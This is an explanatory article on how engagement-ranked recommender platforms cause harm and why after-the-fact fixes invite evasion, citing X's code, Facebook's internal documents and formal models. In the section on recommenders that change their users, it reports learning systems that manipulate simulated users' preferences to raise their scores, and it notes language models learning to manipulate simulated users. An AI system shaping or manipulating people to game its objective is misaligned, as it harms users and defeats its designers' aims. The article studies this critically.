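# Recommender platforms: unintended harms, exploitation, and the limits of fixing problems after they appear

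## How recommender platforms rank content and how they are corrected

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items or accounts a user sees. Amazon ran the first widely known one in the late 1990s to suggest products, and Netflix began recommending films in 2000. Social media companies adopted the technique later. Twitter (now X) and Instagram moved to ranked feeds in 2016, and TikTok built its product around recommendation. Recommender systems now select much of what people see on Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and X, including advertisements.

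Most of these platforms rank content mainly by predicted engagement, meaning measured user actions such as clicks, watch time, comments, reactions and shares. The same platforms have carried propaganda and fraudulent advertising, and have put sexual predators in touch with children, though no company intended this. Companies have mostly responded with reactive correction, changing the system after someone observes a harm in use. The effect of such a change depends on how the ranking works.

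### From a pool of posts to a feed

No platform can carefully score every post for every user, so the software works in stages. Candidate selection quickly and roughly narrows the pool to several hundred or a couple of thousand posts. A prediction model then estimates how likely the user is to take each of several actions on each post. Ranking combines those estimates into one score per post and sorts the posts by that score.

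*A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) follows a single post through the code that X published in 2025. The post was a reply by a paying subscriber whom the viewer did not follow. When a user opens the For You feed, X's software gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from accounts they don't. It drops anything older than 48 hours and anything the user has already seen. A model estimates the probability of 15 kinds of engagement with each remaining post, and the software adds the weighted probabilities to get a score. The software then lowered the example post's score twice, once because the viewer did not follow its author and once because it was a reply, which left about 56% of the original score at the default settings. Further filters can remove posts that X's language model, Grok, has labelled as spam, gore, adult content or violence.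 The software then mixes the remaining posts with advertisements and suggested accounts.

X (2026) gives the scoring rule for a newer version of the system in the documentation of its public code. In ordinary notation it is

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

where each p is the estimated probability that this user will take a particular action on this post, and each w is the weight the company has attached to that action. Likes, replies and reposts carry positive weights. Blocking, muting and reporting carry negative ones, so a post that the model expects to annoy the user sinks. Facebook's ranking formula has had the same basic form, with different actions and weights, while YouTube ranks mainly by how long it expects a person to watch.

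A model learns to predict the probabilities from records of past behaviour. The company sets the weights according to how much it values each action, and can change them. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, give X's 2023 weights as 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like, and report that X cut the reply weight to 5.0 in the weights it published in August 2026. In the example below, two posts with invented probabilities compete for the top of a feed, and only the reply weight changes.

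| Post | Reply | Repost | Like | Score with reply weight 13.5 | Score with reply weight 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a provocative question | 3% | 2% | 10% | 0.475 | 0.220 |
| B: a photograph of a local flood | 1% | 8% | 30% | 0.365 | 0.280 |

Post A's first score is 13.5 × 0.03 + 1.0 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.475, and most of it comes from replies. A ranks above B under the older weight but below B under the newer one, although neither the posts nor the user's habits have changed. The first set of weights favours provocative questions even without a rule about them.

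### Why companies rank by engagement

Engagement is a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that a company trains its system to raise in place of the outcome people want. A company may want users to be happy, return for years and see a lot of advertising. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), Arvind Narayanan points out that none of these goals helps much when the software has to pick the next post for one person, because nobody can trace the effect of that choice on the long-term result. Engagement, by contrast, provides feedback on every post within seconds. Narayanan estimates that a person who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of reactions to more than half a million videos.

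Ranking by predicted engagement also earns platforms money, because a user who keeps scrolling sees more advertisements and is more likely to come back. In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) drew on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms and concluded that this kind of ranking clearly increases how much people use a service and whether they return. Twitter, for example, kept one group of users on a chronological feed for years, and those users saw about 38% fewer posts a day. The ranked feeds in such comparisons also use other signals, such as quality scores, so engagement alone does not account for the whole difference.

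Companies use different measures for different decisions, so it is too simple to say that they "maximise engagement". Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between the terms in the ranking formula, the measures that decide whether a change launches (usually after a test of a week or two), team goals over six to twelve months, and company goals such as revenue or daily users. Predicted clicks may dominate the formula while executives care more about whether people will still use the platform in a year. Short-term and long-term results can differ. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style, a change that a two-week test would have counted as a loss. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group.

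What people do also differs from what they say they value. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking the rules, even when they later tell the company they dislike those posts. Platforms can ask users directly, for example whether a post was worth their time, and five of the seven platforms at the workshop used such answers in some way. These answers come closer than clicks to what users value, but few people respond, so platforms have far less survey data than click data. Companies therefore train models to predict how everyone else would have answered. One platform reported a typical correlation of only about 0.2 between these predictions and real answers.

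### Three routes to harm

Some harms are side effects, meaning that they come from pursuing the ranking objective without anyone having aimed at them. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court found in its *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) that features of Facebook and Instagram, both owned by Meta, recommend children's accounts to adult predators when the algorithms predict that engagement will follow. Although the predators have their own intentions, the software makes the introduction by matching people to whatever they have engaged with before.

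Creators also influence what platforms recommend by adapting to the ranking. Before 2012, YouTube ranked videos by the likelihood of a click, and misleading or sexualised thumbnails became ubiquitous. A former social media producer for Fox News described deliberately posting divisive material because it drew comments. Such creators need not break any rules. They see what spreads and make more of it, and the model then learns from the engagement their new posts attract.

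The remaining route is exploitation, in which outsiders deliberately use a platform's ranking or advertising rules for purposes the platform forbids or did not foresee. In *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, Vendrov and Nixon describe the large recommender systems as under constant attack, including by intelligence agencies trying to sway elections. Fraudulent advertisers also exploit platforms, as do the people behind covert influence networks, sets of accounts that hide who runs them in order to sway public opinion.

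The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A company can reduce a side effect by changing what it ranks for, and the same change may redirect creators' efforts. But a professional fraudster will adapt to any ranking formula, so the company has to find the fraudster, who has a strong incentive to hide.

Real cases mix the three. Facebook found in 2019 that people outside the United States, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the most popular American pages and groups for Black, Christian and Native American users. According to Cunningham and colleagues, their main tactic was to copy and repost material that had already drawn high engagement. The ranking gave such material reach regardless of its source, and the operators chose their posts accordingly, as any creator might. They were also using American identity groups in a way the platform had hardly designed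 them for.

Identifying how a recommender system could cause harm does not establish how much harm it causes. Vendrov and Nixon had listed political radicalisation and reduced cognitive capacity among the effects of recommender systems, but in 2021 they added a note conceding that the evidence for concrete harms was "quite weak and speculative". In Li and Gao's sample of posts about the 2024 US election, those linking to low-credibility sites received on average about a third as many views as those linking to mainstream news. Li and Gao still argue that X's formula helped the low-credibility posts, because these posts did better than they would have under a different formula. That can be true even if they did worse than posts linking to mainstream news.

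### How a correction proceeds

A correction typically starts when users flag a post, an automated system detects an odd pattern, or a journalist or academic publishes a finding. Integrity or trust-and-safety teams then try to work out the cause. Policy staff may write a new rule, and engineers may build a classifier, a model that estimates how likely an item or account is to break a rule, usually from examples that paid reviewers have labelled. The company acts on the classifier's output, and its data scientists measure the result. Meanwhile, people whose posts have lost reach look for a way around the changes. If they change their behaviour to escape a detector or rule but continue the forbidden activity, this is called evasion, and it leads to the next fix.

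In late 2026, for example, creators were studying a correction to X's ranking system almost as soon as X had written it. In *X AI Algorithm Update*, a thread for people who want their posts to reach more people, Mick reported that on November 19 X had added labels for posts that push readers to reply, share or click. X says that predicted replies no longer count towards the score of a post labelled for reply-fishing, but Mick could not confirm that this rule was active because the switch for it is missing from the public code. Mick also reported that X had changed the weight on a predicted "not interested" response four times since August, from −43.2 to −55.72. The thread advised readers that a real exchange was now safe from the new labels, but fishing for replies might not be.

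When a company acts on an item, it can either remove it or demote it, which means leaving it up but showing it to fewer people. The effects of demotion are hard to predict. Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, simulated a post spreading from person to person through a network. Cutting each user's chance of seeing the post by 10% made almost no difference, but cutting it by 20% reduced the post's reach tenfold, because people who didn't see the post couldn't share it. Demotion is also hard to notice from outside, because the post stays up and reach varies so much anyway that its author cannot tell a demotion from bad luck. Bell (2026), in *X is testing a tool that will let users see…*, reported in August that X was testing a feature to tell authors whether it had demoted their posts.

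Companies often measure success by prevalence, the estimated share of all views on their platform that go to rule-breaking content. If 5 views in every 10,000 fall on such content, prevalence is 0.05%. Prevalence usefully counts what people saw, so successfully demoting content lowers it just as removing content does. But a low prevalence can still mean many views of rule-breaking content. At 0.05%, there are five million such views in every ten billion. The estimate also depends on what the rules forbid and whether reviewers recognise violations. If a fraud fools reviewers, they count it as clean, so evasion can lower measured prevalence without reducing harm.

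Measurement may also show that engineers adjusted the wrong part. Li and Gao rebuilt X's 2023 ranking in a simulation and tried changing the weights, including halving the one on replies. This did little to narrow the gap in exposure between low-credibility and mainstream posts and sometimes widened it. A different formula did narrow the gap. It withheld reach until the model predicted enough replies and quotes, on the theory that writing a response takes more thought than pressing a button. However, the simulation held users fixed, did not retrain the model, and included no creators who would learn to solicit replies, a behaviour that X was labelling by November.

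Courts and regulators can also force a correction. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury set penalties of $375 million against Meta, and a judge then considered what the company should have to change. In Europe the main instrument is the Digital Services Act (DSA). Bekavac and Mayer explain that it requires services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the systemic risks they create, including through the design of their recommender systems. These services must also explain their main ranking parameters in plain language, offer at least one recommendation option that does not rely on profiling, and give vetted researchers access to the non-public data needed to assess those risks. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches, which concerned its paid checkmark, its advertising archive and its handling of researchers' access to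 data, but not ranking.

### The evidence and its weak points

Mathematical theory can show that a harm follows from certain assumptions about users, creators and platforms, but not that a real platform meets those assumptions. Internal documents are much better evidence about real platforms, because company staff can run tests that outsiders cannot. But the public has only the documents that someone leaked or a court obtained, and a memo proposing a fix may not show whether the company adopted it.

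Investigators of propaganda and fraud can tie particular accounts to particular people, but their totals cover only the operations they caught, which leaves out the best-hidden ones. Court records are useful because opposing lawyers have challenged the witnesses and exhibits. However, each side selects its evidence to win, and a finding that a company broke the law in one state does not measure how much harm its ranking caused.

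Outside auditors typically set up test accounts or collect what real users see. Bekavac and Mayer note that these methods can show how a system behaves, but not why. Reading the code also has limits. In X's 2025 release, they found 13 places where the running system depended on something X had left out, including the real values of all 30 ranking weights. X has since published weights, but outsiders still cannot confirm that the published code is the code in use.

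Randomised experiments on live feeds give the clearest evidence of cause and effect, because chance alone determines who gets which feed. But most are short, and they compare individuals, so they miss harms that affect both groups, such as any damage a ranking system does to an election or the news business. Experiments on language models, the systems behind chatbots, let researchers choose the training objective and observe what the model learns. However, they usually leave out the creators, advertisers and propagandists whose adaptation has made platforms hard to correct.

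## Theory: why optimising engagement causes harm and why fixes invite evasion

Goodhart's law, a principle from economic policy, holds that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people aim at it. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that starts admitting children from homes with many books because it has learned that they do well. Parents can respond by filling an attic with books that nobody reads.

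Engagement is vulnerable to the same problem. Ranking software increases it, creators pursue it, and companies base their fixes on other measures that people can pursue in turn. Several mathematical models describe the consequences and the conditions under which the harm can be corrected later.

### What an incomplete objective leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study a system that optimises only some of the things its designer values. In one example, the designer of a recommender system wants to maximise the sum of four quantities: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Users' attention and screen space are limited, which the model represents by capping the sum of the four quantities' squares at 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being extremely hard, so the designer tells the system to maximise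 only revenue and engagement quality.

The table below traces one path the system could take. The starting values are invented, and no value can fall below zero.

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy (revenue + quality) | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 18 |
| Middle | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

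The proxy rises throughout. The total also rises at first, because the feed starts with so little revenue that it can gain four units by giving up two of well-being. After the middle row the trade gets worse, but the system keeps making it because diversity and well-being don't count towards its score, and the designer ends up worse off than at the start.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version of this. If the proxy covers only some of the attributes the designer values, the system will eventually push total value below any given level, however low, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. Even from the highest-scoring state at or above that level, the system can raise the proxy score by reducing an omitted attribute a little further and increasing one that the proxy counts. The highest scores must therefore lie in states below that level.

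The theorem requires that the designer wants more of every attribute and that resources are limited. Moving the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or unacceptable, which is typically the case when each attribute brings diminishing returns. The system must also keep the same proxy forever and raise it as high as possible.

Real platforms fit the theorem's assumptions only loosely. Attention is limited, but no company pushes engagement to its maximum, and most add quality scores or survey answers to their formulas. The theorem also gives no timescale, so a platform could spend years between the first row and the middle one, where raising the proxy helps.

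Including everything in the objective does not solve the problem if the weights are slightly off. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent can wait at an instrumental goal, which is useful only as a step towards something else, or go on to the real goal. Reaching the real goal gives a large reward, M, but the agent must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. If the designer mistakenly gives the instrumental goal a reward of M/20, the agent gets the highest average reward by staying there forever. Engagement may be a goal of this kind for a company that wants it mainly as a means to satisfied users.

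Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also ask whether the designer can fix things along the way by regularly giving the system a new proxy. They find that this works under three conditions:

- The system must be efficient, meaning that it takes from the omitted attributes only what it turns into gains on the proxy. Without this condition a single step could do unlimited damage, and the safest choice is to switch the system off immediately.
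- At each update, the designer must choose the attributes for which a little more of the limited resource would add the most value.
- The system must change the world slowly compared with the time between updates.

In the table, the designer is right to pursue revenue at the start, when there is so little of it. By the middle row, extra attention is worth the same wherever it goes, so the designer should stop pursuing more revenue.

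This supports reactive correction, but it requires the designer to notice that well-being is falling, who originally left it out because it was so hard to measure. The model also has no creators or fraudsters, so nobody in it responds to the new proxy.

### Engagement near the prohibited line

In a note of 15 November 2018 on how Facebook polices content, Zuckerberg wrote that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking the rules (VWS, 2020). According to the note, Facebook's research suggests that this happens wherever the company draws the line. Facebook saw it with photographs just short of nudity and with offensive posts that did not quite count as hate speech. Zuckerberg thought it might also apply to the groups people join. The Dutch health ministry, VWS, released the copy cited here, which a Facebook employee had sent by email.

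If this is right, stricter rules don't remove the incentive to post provocative material, because creators can move to the new limit. Zuckerberg preferred demotion. Facebook would train classifiers to recognise borderline posts, then show each post to fewer people the closer it came to the limit, so that creators no longer gained from being provocative. YouTube also began demoting borderline videos.

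A small example shows how a ban differs from demotion. Suppose a post with harmfulness x, from 0 to 1, gets engagement of 1 + 4x, so the most harmful post gets five times the engagement of a harmless one. A creator chooses x solely to maximise engagement.

Suppose the platform removes everything with a harmfulness of 0.8 or more. The creator then gets the most engagement, almost 4.2, from a post just under 0.8. If the platform lowers the limit to 0.6, the best choice is a post just under 0.6, with engagement of almost 3.4. The stricter limit reduces harm, but the post that gets the most engagement is still the one closest to the limit.

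Now the creator discovers a disguise, such as a deliberate misspelling, that lowers the classifier's score by 0.2. A post with harmfulness just under 0.8 now scores just under 0.6 and stays up, so the disguise cancels the effect of the stricter ban. The disguise is worth using whenever its drawbacks for the creator amount to less than the 0.8 units of engagement it wins back.

With demotion, the platform instead multiplies each post's reach by (1 − λx), where a larger λ means a stronger penalty. The creator's reward becomes

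(1 + 4x)(1 − λx) = 1 + (4 − λ)x − 4λx²

which is highest where its slope, 4 − λ − 8λx, equals zero. That gives x = (4 − λ)/(8λ). The last column of the table shows the creator's best choice when the same disguise also fools the demotion classifier.

| Strength of demotion (λ) | Best x | Reward at that point | Best x with the disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 2.53 | 0.975 |
| 1 | 0.375 | 1.56 | 0.475 |
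| 4 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.2 |

Strong demotion removes the incentive to post harmful material, which no ban in the example does. The disguise also weakens it somewhat less, raising the best x by 0.1 at λ = 1, compared with 0.2 under a ban. But weak demotion may achieve very little. At λ = 0.5 the creator would prefer to post at 0.875, so if the platform also bans everything from 0.8 upwards, the best choice is still just under 0.8, as it was without demotion.

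All of this depends on the number 4, which is invented. If engagement were 1 + 0.5x instead, a λ of 0.5 would be enough to bring the best x down to 0. The same policy could therefore solve the problem on one platform and barely reduce it on another, and Zuckerberg's note gives no figures from which an outsider could tell which case applies to Facebook. Models like this one show which way creators have reason to move, but not how large the effect is on a real platform.

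The example also assumes that harm itself attracts engagement. People may instead be drawn to whatever is nearly forbidden. If so, a post just under the new limit of 0.6 would attract as much engagement as one just under the old limit of 0.8 did, and the stricter ban would not reduce the creator's reward.

Finally, the classifier in the example makes no mistakes about undisguised posts, but Zuckerberg admits in his note that Facebook's reviewers made the wrong decision more than one time in ten for some types of content. A strong penalty based on such decisions also punishes people who have done nothing wrong. In January 2025, Zuckerberg complained of "too many mistakes and too much censorship" and announced that Meta would replace its American fact-checkers with notes written by users (Hendrix, 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg Announces Major Changes to Meta's Content Moderation Policies and Operations*).

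### How people respond to a published rule

The creator with the disguise is playing a game that Hardt and colleagues analysed in general form and called strategic classification. One player, Jury, publishes a classifier. The other, Contestant, sees it and may change some of the features the classifier uses, but each change reduces Contestant's payoff. Jury wants to judge people by their original features. Contestant gets +1 if accepted and −1 if rejected. Acceptance therefore adds 2, and Contestant will cheat to get it whenever the changes subtract less than 2.

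If Jury knows the costs, it can often allow for the cheating in advance. Suppose the school wants children from homes with more than 100 books, and each extra book costs parents 0.05. They will buy up to 39 books but not 40, because 40 would cost 2, which is all that a place is worth to them. The school can therefore set the bar at 140. Families with more than 100 books will buy enough to reach it, the rest won't, and the school gets exactly the pupils it wanted. However, a family with 110 books has to buy 30 useless ones to get a place that its child should have had anyway.

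*One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (2023) makes the same point more generally. If the designer knows exactly how each user will respond, gaming need not, in principle, reduce accuracy, although it can still burden users. In the worked example, a platform that knew about the disguise could lower its ban threshold from 0.6 to 0.4 so that nothing worse than 0.6 got through. Honest creators posting at 0.5 would then have to disguise their posts or lose them.

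In practice a platform seldom knows how hard each disguise is to adopt. It usually learns of a disguise after people have begun to use it, and a trick that is hard for a hobbyist may be easy for a professional fraudster. Even full knowledge of the difficulty may not be enough. Hardt and colleagues found an efficient method for cases in which a given set of features is equally hard to reach wherever a person starts. Without that restriction, they proved that no efficient method can always come close to the best classifier unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

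Hardt and colleagues also tested their method on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of which were spam. They roughly estimated how difficult each change to a message would be for a spammer. Removing a link is difficult because the link is usually the point of the message, whereas adding or removing words is easy. A classifier that relied on the features that were difficult to change beat a standard one even when there was only a little gaming, and it still did when the estimates were considerably off. But the gaming was simulated, so no actual spammer had a chance to respond to the new classifier or to find a way of hiding links that its designers had not thought of.

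Hardt and colleagues consider keeping a classifier secret a fragile defence, because details leak and outsiders can work out much of the rule from its decisions. Working out the rule is particularly easy on a platform, where anyone can post several versions of the same thing and see which ones stay up.

Their model treats every response as cheating, which is too pessimistic. A student who studies harder because an exam rewards it also learns something. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) extends the theory to cases like this, where the actions that change a person's features can also improve the outcome the classifier is meant to predict.

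*Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024) models creators who divide their effort between quality and tricks such as misleading headlines. Both attract engagement, but tricks take less effort. Because ranking on engagement changes what creators make, a platform may get more engagement by ranking on something else. This is consistent with what happened at YouTube, where total watch time eventually rose after the company lowered the ranking of tabloid-style videos.

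Users can game a recommender system too, sometimes with good results. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) models a platform that has learned too little about a minority's tastes and so shows minority users whatever the majority likes. If enough majority users deliberately engage with the minority's favourites, the software learns those tastes and the minority gets better recommendations. The extra engagement has to be large enough for the software to detect, but not so large that it treats the volunteers as members of the minority.

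Fedorova and colleagues tested the idea with data from Goodreads, a site for book lovers. They altered the records to look as if many fans of popular books had also engaged with ten little-known authors, then trained a recommender on the altered data. Its suggestions for readers with niche tastes improved considerably, with very little loss of overall accuracy. Such a campaign also helps a platform that optimises only for engagement, because the volunteers engage more than they otherwise would. In a survey of 100 users of recommender platforms, 32 said they had engaged with content, or avoided it, to influence what others would see. A platform that treats all coordinated behaviour as manipulation would suppress helpful campaigns along with harmful ones.

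### Recommenders that change their users

So far we have treated users' tastes as fixed. But a system scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score either by learning to predict people better or by making them more predictable. It might do the second by driving away users with varied interests, or by strengthening an interest that is easy to serve. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, investigated when a learning system will learn to make people more predictable.

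In their simplest test, a program had to predict two random numbers, and a deliberately bad guess about one made the other easier to predict in the next round. Ordinary training almost never found this trick, because it only adjusted the program to reduce its current error. The researchers then added population-based training, a common technique that runs many copies of a program and periodically replaces the worst with copies of the best. The programs then often used the trick, because copies that happened to make their own future predictions easier scored better and survived. The programs were still scored on prediction error, so an engineer who adopted the technique just to speed up training would have had no warning.

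The same thing happened in a simulated news service, in which seeing an article increased a user's interest in its topic, and users who disliked their recommendations came back less often. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate and also changed users' interests faster and further. After a few hundred steps, the audience had usually shrunk to a single type of user. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than about 60% accurate, which suggests that weaker ones couldn't exploit the way users responded.

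Krueger and colleagues also tried to fix this by moving each copy between separate groups of users, so that it could not benefit from its own influence. The fix worked in the simple tests but failed in the news service. They stress that they programmed the simulated users' interests to change. The experiment shows that a training method can increase such changes, but not how easily real readers' interests change.

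In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) compared a recommender that pursued immediate engagement with one trained to maximise long-run engagement. Their simulated users gradually adopted preferences that the feed made convenient to hold, and users with certain preferences were easier to engage because they chose more predictably. The long-run recommender steered most users towards one of those preferences and scored 7.49 for engagement, against 5.71 for the short-run one. When the researchers scored the same recommendations by the users' initial preferences, the long-run recommender scored −0.08 and the short-run one 1.99. The short-run recommender also shifted users' preferences, though less.

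They proposed predicting such shifts before launch and penalising them during training. They compared each user's predicted preferences with the original ones and with those the user would have developed on a feed of random items. With the penalty, the long-run recommender's score by users' original preferences rose from −0.08 to 6.21. Its engagement fell by about 30%, to 5.28, which was lower than even the short-run recommender's. A company would have to accept that loss voluntarily or under pressure from a regulator.

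Predicting harm, unlike correcting it afterwards, doesn't require anyone to be harmed first, but it does require a good model of how people change. Carroll and colleagues trained such a model on records of past behaviour, and it correctly rated the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one. But when they trained both recommenders against this model, it overestimated the unpenalised one's combined score, giving 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. A company relying on that score to decide whether its system was good enough to launch could have been badly misled.

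The researchers chose conditions that rewarded changing people's preferences, and they wrote that nobody had yet measured how much harmful influence of this kind occurs in practice. Others have since trained language models that learned to manipulate simulated users.

### Safety scores that improve while exposure stays the same

Numerical safety scores increasingly serve as evidence that a platform is complying with the DSA or Britain's Online Safety Act. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) shows that Goodhart's law applies to these scores as well as to engagement, so regulators may not avoid the problems with engagement by measuring harm directly.

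In their model, an automated detector gives every item a score between 0 and 1, and the platform passes its audit if the average score of what it shows stays below a published limit. The same harmful item can exist in several versions, for instance with a different caption, thumbnail or wording. The versions are equally harmful but don't all get the same score. A platform can therefore lower its average by switching to lower-scoring versions, without changing how much harm users are exposed to.

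Burnat and Davidson invented a catalogue of four harmless and three harmful items. The detector scored each harmful item at 0.85 or higher in its original version and at 0.15 or lower in an altered version. With the limit at 0.10, the platform could pass the audit while showing only harmful content, and it had a reason to, because the harmful items were more engaging. On a real platform, ranking software that maximised engagement subject to a cap on the safety score could make the same selection without anyone intending to cheat.

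They propose giving every version of an item the highest score that any of its versions receives. Switching versions then gains the platform nothing. The rule also gives the regulator a guarantee:

share of harmful views ≤ average score ÷ α

where α is the lowest score that any harmful item has under the new rule. In the catalogue α is 0.85, so with a limit of 0.20 harmful content can make up at most 0.20 ÷ 0.85, or about 24%, of what the platform shows. When the platform chose the most engaging selection that would pass, the actual figure was 7.4%. Across 500 randomly generated catalogues with the same limit, the average share of harmful views was 100% under the original scoring and 11.6% under the new one. The platform's average engagement score fell from 0.887 to 0.684.

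These percentages come from invented catalogues, in which every harmful item was given a low-scoring version. How often real platforms have such versions, and how many of them they show, is unknown. The guarantee also requires the auditor to know in advance which versions belong together, so it does not cover a disguise that nobody has listed. It requires correct labels too. An auditor who labels 99% of items correctly can still be badly wrong about a platform's total harm, because the platform can direct all of its traffic to the remaining 1%.

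## Internal documents: Facebook's 2018 ranking change and its repairs

In January 2018 Facebook changed the objective of its News Feed, the ranked list of posts that users see when they open the app. Over the next three years its staff studied the consequences, proposed repairs and argued about them in internal posts. Frances Haugen, who had worked on the company's civic integrity team, disclosed many of these documents to the US securities regulator and Congress in 2021. The Wall Street Journal used them that September for its Facebook Files series, and a consortium of 17 news organisations published their own reports in October.

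### Why Facebook changed the objective

Comments, likes and reshares on Facebook fell through 2017. For years, people had also been writing fewer posts of their own, such as a paragraph and a photo about a dog that had died. Hagey and Horwitz report in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* that the company feared people would eventually stop using Facebook. A data scientist wrote in 2020 that the teams studying the decline "never really figured out why", although they suspected that professionally made video was part of the problem.

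Zuckerberg presented the change as a sacrifice, saying he expected users to spend less time on Facebook. He cited research showing that passively watching videos was worse for people's well-being than interacting with friends. Internally, staff cited both users' well-being and the risk of losing users. An employee in a training video spoke of an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies, and added that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

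The new objective was a score called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Staff had little more than a month to decide how much each kind of interaction should count. According to Metz in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, they surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about the feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They also used experiments in which some posts got a few more likes or comments than usual, to predict how many new posts people would write in response. The weights therefore partly reflected what kept people posting, and keeping them posting had been the company's problem in 2017.

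| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji (such as "love" or "angry"), or reshare without added text | 5 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment usually counted as significant if it contained at least five different words. Facebook then multiplied the points by 0.5 if the two people merely belonged to the same group, and by 0.3 if they were strangers. The points measured past interactions, while the feed ranked posts by the interactions Facebook's models predicted.

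Suppose that the models correctly predict responses to two invented posts, a family photograph and a link to an article about immigration, and that interactions between friends count in full.

| Interaction | Family photograph | Immigration article |
|---|---|---|
| Likes | 60 (60 points) | 20 (20 points) |
| Reactions | 20 "love" (100 points) | 30 "angry" (150 points) |
| Reshares without text | 0 | 8 (40 points) |
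| Significant comments | 4 (120 points) | 12 (360 points) |
| Total | 280 points | 570 points |

The article gets twice the photograph's score from fewer interactions, and most of its points come from 12 comments. If all the article's interactions had come from strangers, it would score only 171, less than the photograph. But the formula could not distinguish an argument between friends from a pleasant conversation. Jenna Burrell, a researcher at the nonprofit Data & Society, told Metz that the survey did not seem to include questions about the content of posts or comments.

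According to an internal note from November 2019, the change raised interactions, as intended, along with daily users, revenue and the time people spent looking at their feeds during 2018. Hagey and Horwitz, citing tests from August 2018, report that time on Facebook fell as predicted and that the decline in comments slowed. The accounts may differ because the first covers time in the News Feed and the second covers time on the whole platform. The gains also varied by country. By April 2018 the new objective was reducing daily use on Android phones in India, and by the end of September Facebook had identified 11 countries where it would show more video.

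### What staff found

In the summer of 2018, Facebook repeatedly surveyed its users and found that many thought their feeds had got worse. That autumn Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain that the new ranking rewarded divisive material. One of BuzzFeed's successes was "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which got 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Its news videos and articles on animals and self-care did poorly. Peretti wrote that his staff felt pressure to make bad content or underperform.

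Peretti had a commercial interest, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year. But a Facebook researcher looked into the matter in November 2018 and found that BuzzFeed links got more clicks when the posts carrying them had more negative comments. The researcher then examined 13 other popular publishers and websites and concluded that the problem went far beyond BuzzFeed. These findings are evidence that publishers could profit from provoking people, but weaker evidence that the 2018 change was responsible, because a scandal may attract both clicks and angry comments under any ranking.

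Political parties in several European countries complained of a similar incentive, according to an April 2019 internal report by two Facebook researchers. The social media team of one Polish party estimated that it had raised the negative share of its posts from 50% to 80%, explicitly because of the new ranking. Spanish parties told the researchers that they tried not to attack their opponents so harshly, but that "you use what works".

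These were the parties' own explanations, and blaming Facebook may have been convenient. Stars and Stripes (2021) carried a Washington Post investigation that compared the complaints with public data. The analytics firm Sotrender found that negative posts by major Polish parties were more likely to be widely shared after 2018, as the parties had said. But Civic Platform, one of the two largest parties, had become more negative in 2015, before the change. The other, Law and Justice, became more positive on its main page after 2018. The data covered only official pages, and much of the parties' online fighting happened elsewhere.

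Facebook's researchers also wrote that "misinformation, toxicity, and violent content are inordinately prevalent among reshares", though Hagey and Horwitz quote no figure for this. Cunningham and colleagues describe two related internal analyses. In 2019 Facebook found that posts with higher predicted engagement were significantly more likely to rate as low quality on its own scale. In 2020 staff compared posts' reach with survey answers about whether the posts were good or bad for the world. Among posts with very high reach, especially the top 1–2%, "bad" answers were more common than average and "good" answers less common. A company that ranks by engagement needs to know about such correlations, even though they don't explain why people respond to poor material.

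### The anger reaction

Facebook had added "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry" to the like button five years before the leak. In 2017 it began to count each of them as five likes, reasoning that choosing an emoji took more effort and showed a stronger response. Merrill and Oremus (2021) report in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* that a staff member then warned that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait, to which a colleague replied, "It's possible."

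| Period | Weight of "angry" | Weight of "love" and "sad" |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| After the first cut, in 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| After a second cut, in 2020 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| From about October 2020 | 0 | 2 |

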